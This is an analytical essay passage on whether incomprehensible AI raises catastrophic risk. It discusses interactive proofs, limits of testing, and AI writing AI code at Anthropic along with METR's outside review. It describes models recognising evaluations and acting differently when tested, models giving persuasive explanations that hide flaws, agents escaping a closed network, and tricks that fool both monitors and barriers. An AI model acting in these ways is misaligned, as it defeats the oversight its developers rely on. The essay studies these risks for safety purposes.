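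Tao has published at least one digestion himself. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) cites his post of 21 July, "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample". The conjecture is about maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends the point (x, y) to (x + y², y). This map scales small areas by the same factor, 1, everywhere. Another polynomial map reverses it by sending (u, v) to (u − v², v). The conjecture said that every polynomial map can be reversed by another polynomial map if its factor is the same everywhere and isn't zero. A counterexample is a map with a constant, nonzero factor that no polynomial map reverses. People can often confirm a counterexample with ordinary algebra, for instance by finding two points that the map sends to the same place. They still wouldn't know where the map came from or how to find others like it, so even a result that people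 can check by hand may need digesting.

The Riemann proof will be a much bigger job, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects to take years. Lean users already have one tool for it, called a blueprint. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a blueprint as a map of every statement in a proof and how the statements depend on one another. Volunteers used one to divide up the work of formalizing a famous theorem about primes. They started from a proof that people understood, whereas mathematicians would have to extract a map of the Riemann proof from the finished code. Even if they succeed, mathematicians may understand the proof only collectively, as physicists understand the discovery of the Higgs boson.

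### Convincing someone who cannot see the difference

Lean checks every step of a proof. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described another method, the interactive proof, in which a checker asks questions that a liar would probably get wrong.

The standard illustration involves a colour-blind tester and two balls that look identical to her. A friend says that one is red and the other green. To test him, she repeats these steps:

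1. She shows him the balls, one in each hand.
2. She puts them behind her back and secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she swaps the balls.
3. She shows him the balls again and asks whether she swapped them.

If the balls differ in colour, he can answer correctly every time, but if they are the same, he can only guess, with a 1/2 chance of being right in each round. His chance of guessing right in all twenty rounds is (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. Twenty correct answers therefore give the tester excellent evidence that the balls differ, though she still has no idea what red and green look like.

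In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that this method works for any question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if that would take an astronomically long time. A tester with an ordinary computer and a coin can check a far more powerful prover's answer to such a question. For example, she can check an answer about whether one player can force a win in many board games, provided that the number of moves isn't too large, without searching all the possible games herself.

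Some AI researchers hope to adapt the idea by having two machines argue in front of a human judge. For the queen sacrifice with 177,147 lines of play, a judge could ask a second engine, as strong as the first, to choose the best defence at every turn. She would then need to follow only one line, and if it ended in mate, she would have good reason to believe that the sacrifice wins. This works only if the second engine is really searching for a refutation. It also helps that a judge who knows the rules can recognize checkmate.

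The test with the balls has similar requirements. The tester must know the right answer in every round, which she does because she swaps the balls herself, and her friend must not be able to see behind her back. If he can see the swaps in a mirror, he can pass any number of rounds with two identical balls, and his perfect score will look the same as an honest friend's.

### Plans in the open world

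Even a certified theorem about fluids doesn't settle what real fluids do. The Navier–Stokes equations treat a fluid as perfectly continuous, but water is made of molecules and will never reach infinite speed. Lean can confirm what follows from the equations, but not whether they describe a real river closely enough for a given purpose.

The gap is much wider for most plans. Suppose a machine recommends ending malaria by releasing genetically altered mosquitoes. To check this in Lean, someone would need a formal statement that the plan will end malaria without doing serious harm, but nobody can list every serious harm in advance. They would also need axioms about mosquitoes, the animals that eat them, the parasite's ability to adapt and the governments that might interfere. They could prove a theorem about a computer model of all this, but the theorem would apply to the real world only to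 the extent that the model was accurate.

She also can't easily use the tester's method of asking again and again. To be 95% confident that an action has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, she would need about 3,000 independent trials without one. This is because an action with exactly that risk would get through 3,000 trials safely about 5% of the time. A company can test 3,000 computer chips, but there is only one Earth on which to release the mosquitoes, and some of the harm might take decades to appear.

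Many plans do allow partial checks. People could try the mosquitoes on a remote island first, confirm in a laboratory that the altered gene does what the machine predicted, and choose a version that dies out unless someone keeps releasing more. As with the medieval observer's air conditioner, people can make these checks without understanding how the plan works, but the checks work badly on a plan that has to go ahead everywhere at once or that nobody can undo.

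People usually deal with such plans by understanding them. An ecologist who knows why the mosquitoes should spread can say what might stop them, watch for signs of it and change the plan in time. A mathematician could use a proven Riemann hypothesis without this kind of understanding, because the proof would cover every case. Someone who can neither check a plan nor understand it has to rely on the machine's record on other plans, which may not have been much like this one.

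## What does incomprehensibility change about catastrophic risk?

Doctors often rely on a treatment's record because they can't explain how it works. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it reduces pain and fever, and nobody fully understands how general anaesthetics make people unconscious. So people can sometimes use a thing safely without understanding it, and opacity alone doesn't make a machine dangerous. Catastrophic risks are harder to manage this way, because nobody can run repeated trials of a plan that might kill millions of people or permanently end human control over events.

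### What a drug trial can and can't establish

Suppose researchers take 10,000 patients with heart disease and give a new drug to half of them, chosen at random, and a dummy pill to the rest. Over three years, 400 patients die on the dummy pill and 320 on the drug. Because the groups were chosen at random, any differences between them at the start are due to luck. If the drug had no effect, luck would produce a gap in deaths this large only about one time in 500. Doctors now have good evidence that the drug saves lives, even if they don't know how it works.

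This evidence is useful only if future patients resemble those in the trial, the tablets stay the same and any serious harm appears within three years. If doctors turn out to be wrong about the drug, they can stop prescribing it before it harms everybody.

Millions of people took the hay fever drug terfenadine safely, but it sometimes caused fatal heart rhythms in patients who were also taking certain antifungal drugs or antibiotics. Researchers found that the liver normally converts nearly all of the terfenadine into another substance before it can reach the heart, and that the other drugs block the enzyme responsible. Once they knew this mechanism, they could predict which further combinations would be dangerous without waiting for more deaths. They could not have predicted these dangers from the record of safe use, because it covered only the conditions in which people had already taken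 the drug.

Unlike a pill in a clinical trial, a machine can sometimes detect that it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators announced that software in some Volkswagen diesel cars recognized official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed the excess emissions, because the software would have turned the controls on each time.

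Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately. A neural network could learn similar behaviour in training if acting differently when it detected a test earned it a good score. Language models can recognize at least some tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, sometimes wrote during evaluations that it suspected it was being tested. A good result is harder to interpret when a model recognizes the test, although recognizing it doesn't mean the model cheated.

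### Three routes to harm

As Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism brought out, our failure to understand a machine's reasons is not evidence that they are hostile. An argument that runs from incomprehension to catastrophe needs further premises. The most direct version concerns approval:

1. A machine proposes a plan whose effects the reviewers can't judge.
2. The tests they can run beforehand don't reveal the harm.
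3. They approve the plan anyway.
4. The harm is enormous and hard to undo.

People have already gone through the first three steps without a superintelligence. Around 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a refrigerator coolant. They didn't burn and were almost non-toxic, so they seemed much safer than the gases they replaced. Two chemists worked out in 1974 that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and governments agreed to phase them out in 1987, after decades of use. A machine's plans could have side effects that are harder to trace, but nobody has yet shown an AI plan going through all four steps on a catastrophic scale. Reviewers could also avoid the third step by refusing every plan they can't judge, though refusing gets harder after they have approved fifty such plans and all of them went well.

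Evaluators may also fail to test for a dangerous ability because they can't conceive of it, and someone, or the system itself, may use the ability before they notice. There is good evidence that networks can have abilities nobody expected. For example, they can identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which doctors had no idea was possible. There is also evidence that evaluators struggle to keep up with models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that models now reach the top scores within months on tests meant to challenge them for years. But those tests measure abilities that people did think of. The stronger claim that some abilities are beyond anything evaluators could imagine applies the idea of strong cognitive uncontainability to testing, and it remains a conjecture.

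Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by testing for outcomes. For example, an evaluator can put an agent in a closed computer network and check whether anything outside the network changes, without having to imagine how the agent might get out. But she still has to think of the outcome, the agent has to attempt it during the test, and the test has to be safe to run.

The remaining route to catastrophe is persuasion. If a full explanation is too long for a reviewer, the machine has to shorten it, and the short version may leave out something that would have changed the reviewer's decision. Yampolskiy compares this to telling a small child that a stork brings babies. He also warns that a machine could tailor its explanations to a particular listener's limitations. A model's explanation can already be wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added two numbers, it described a method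 it hadn't used. That mistake was harmless, and nothing suggests the model meant to deceive anyone.

Mistakes like this become more dangerous if something selects explanations for being convincing. Suppose a reviewer would spot the flaw in a bad plan from 95% of the explanations a machine might give her. If the machine drafts 100 explanations, and each independently has a 5% chance of hiding the flaw, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one would fool her. A machine that was trying to win her approval and could predict her reactions would show her that one. Adding a second reviewer, whose mistakes are independent of hers, cuts the chance that some draft would fool both of them to about 22%, but with 1,000 drafts it rises above 90%. This could happen even if the reviewers were capable of understanding the flaw. It is uncertain whether a machine would try to win approval rather than inform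 reviewers, but developers who train models on people's ratings risk encouraging this.

### When AI designs AI

Companies increasingly use AI to build more AI, and all three routes could operate at once in that work. Engineers can't explain most of a large network's weights, but they have at least understood the methods that produced them. If AI systems start to invent those methods, people could lose that understanding too.

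The most detailed published figures are in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code that company records attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the records have gaps and automatic tools also wrote some of the other lines. A typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

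In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a measure of research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. This is one level below full autonomy, which Claude hadn't reached in any area that Anthropic measured.

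Anthropic compiled these figures itself from Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that companies may use AI to evaluate the work of AI.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has provided a partial outside check, spending about eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which mainly assisted human researchers. Staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive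 as they would be without AI. A person's output isn't the same as the company's rate of progress, but the gap between 12 and 1.9 is a reason not to treat staff estimates as measurements of progress.

Other people can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would give away commercial secrets and could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). So the public's ignorance here is at least partly due to secrecy, and a person with access might fully understand the missing evidence.

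None of these figures measures how well Anthropic's staff understand what Claude produces, because engineers can understand code they didn't write and may no longer understand code they wrote two years ago. The most relevant evidence is what staff think of the code's quality, because Anthropic defines good code partly as code that another engineer can understand and build on. Many employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about equal, though others disagree. If they are right, most of the code is readable, but staff may not have read it carefully.

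If a reviewer used to need an hour to read an engineer's daily output and the engineer now produces eight times as much code, reading it with the same care would take a whole working day. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and Claude now checks proposed changes too. The company estimates that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. One employee said of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That is one person's remark, but people really can lose understanding because there are too many steps to follow, even when no single step is too difficult.

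Anthropic's monitoring system also shows people very little of what its agents do. Mint reports that one part of the system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of the most serious to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two per thousand. Together these figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read at most about one in a million through this channel. Engineers also supervise their own agents directly. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, which suggests that people still control much of the work.

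Anthropic could measure understanding more directly by picking merged changes at random, asking the responsible engineer what would happen if a particular part were removed, and then removing it in a test copy to check the answer. If engineers' predictions became less accurate over the years, that would be a much better warning than the share of lines that Claude wrote.

Small gaps in understanding could also accumulate. If each major change to the training recipe builds on the last, and people have a 90% chance of being able to explain each one, they have only about a 35% chance of being able to explain ten in a row. This assumes that nobody goes back to study the changes they couldn't explain, and AI might make that study easier. Anthropic considers it possible that models will solve AI safety problems that people haven't, but also that rare misbehaviour will compound as models build their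 successors, becoming "more frequent but less understood". There isn't yet evidence to show which outcome is more likely.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewer METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

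### Why some people expect less trouble

The writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but nobody considers squirrels smarter than people. Kelly thinks engineers always face trade-offs, so no machine will do everything better than we do. He expects many kinds of alien minds, each with its own strengths.

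Kelly is right that a single scale can mislead, but one mind can still be better than another if it is at least as good on every dimension that matters and better on some. Trade-offs make this harder when both minds have the same resources, but a data centre has far more power and memory than a brain. A machine also doesn't need to beat people at everything to be dangerous. Beating them at breaking into computers might be enough. And if Kelly is right that the main value of AI is that it thinks differently from us, we should expect more trouble following its thinking.

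Kelly's stronger argument is against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can find out how cells age by thinking alone. It takes experiments, and cells grow at their own speed, which gives people time to watch what a machine is doing. This delay helps less with AI research, where many of the experiments are computer programs. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to make a small training program run faster. Their average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

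Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that an AI should be compared with people who also have AI, because people have always extended their abilities with tools. They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. A brilliant system with no access to money, laboratories or other computers can't do much directly, so people can limit harm by limiting what they let it control.

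Incomprehensible intelligence does not automatically lead to catastrophe, because people can limit a machine's power without understanding how it thinks. A company can refuse to give a machine its bank password, for example. But people gain a lot by handing over power, which weakens this safeguard. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August because they were useful. Tools also help people keep up only if people can trust those tools, and a second opaque AI may make the same mistakes as the first.

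David Manheim, who writes about risks from AI, points out that many useful products have to be understandable to the people who use them. If a superintelligence planned a city that residents couldn't find their way around, it would be a bad city. The same should be true of a tax form or a kitchen. But a product can be easy to use even if its internal workings are incomprehensible. Passengers can read a metro map without understanding the software that keeps the trains apart. The argument is weaker still for products that people never handle, such as computer chips, and for weapons, whose victims don't need to understand them.

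### What people could do

One response is to accept only outputs that people can verify independently. As with the Riemann proof, a checker can confirm a result that no one understands. But people would have to give up most other advice and spend a lot of effort specifying exactly what to check. They would also remain vulnerable to anything they left out. For example, in January 2018 researchers revealed that attackers could steal passwords from most modern computers by measuring how long certain operations took. The processors had calculated the right answers, but their designers hadn't required that the timing reveal nothing about secret data.

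People could instead insist on designs they understand. Yampolskiy objects that a machine limited to explainable decisions will sometimes have to pass over the best one, and that doing so could itself be unsafe. How much is lost varies from case to case. In the 1990s researchers built several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One of the readable models had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. The team decided not to use the most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned the same rule, along with others that nobody could see. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues reported a readable model that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones, so insisting on readability sacrificed almost no accuracy in this case. It would sacrifice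 much more with the retinal photographs, where the features people have identified explain only a small part of the network's ability. People can also understand a design and still miss its effects, as they did with CFCs.

Interpretability would let people keep opaque systems and study them, but it takes labour and computing power, and it still explains only a small part of what a model does. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic spent about 6% of its AI research computing on all kinds of safety work in a sample week in July, excluding work that helped safety and capability equally. Better interpretability would help researchers detect deceptive explanations, because they could compare what a model writes with what happens inside it. But it wouldn't show what a plan will do in the world. Someone who knew exactly why a machine had recommended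 releasing altered mosquitoes would still need to find out how the mosquitoes behave.

Regulators could put the burden of proof on developers by requiring a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain introduced this requirement for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. A developer might argue that its monitor misses one dangerous action in 100, and that the barriers around the system fail to stop one in 100. If these failures are independent, a dangerous action has a one in 10,000 chance of getting past both. But the chance rises to one in 100 if any trick that fools the monitor also gets past the barriers, so a good reviewer would ask whether the failures are independent.

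Writing and reviewing safety cases takes time and skilled people, and a safety case can't cover a hazard that nobody has thought of. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official inquiry found its safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it had assumed the plane was safe. A safety case is also a long explanation written to persuade, so reviewers would need to be especially careful if an AI had helped write it.

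The last option is to slow development, which would delay new medicines and other benefits. Anthropic says more time would probably be good, and that it expects it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It doubts that one company could achieve much alone, because less cautious developers could catch up. Several companies in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another, which is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Even a successful slowdown wouldn't explain the systems already in use unless researchers used the extra time to study them. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic could halve its current pace and still improve its models about as fast as it did before October 2025.
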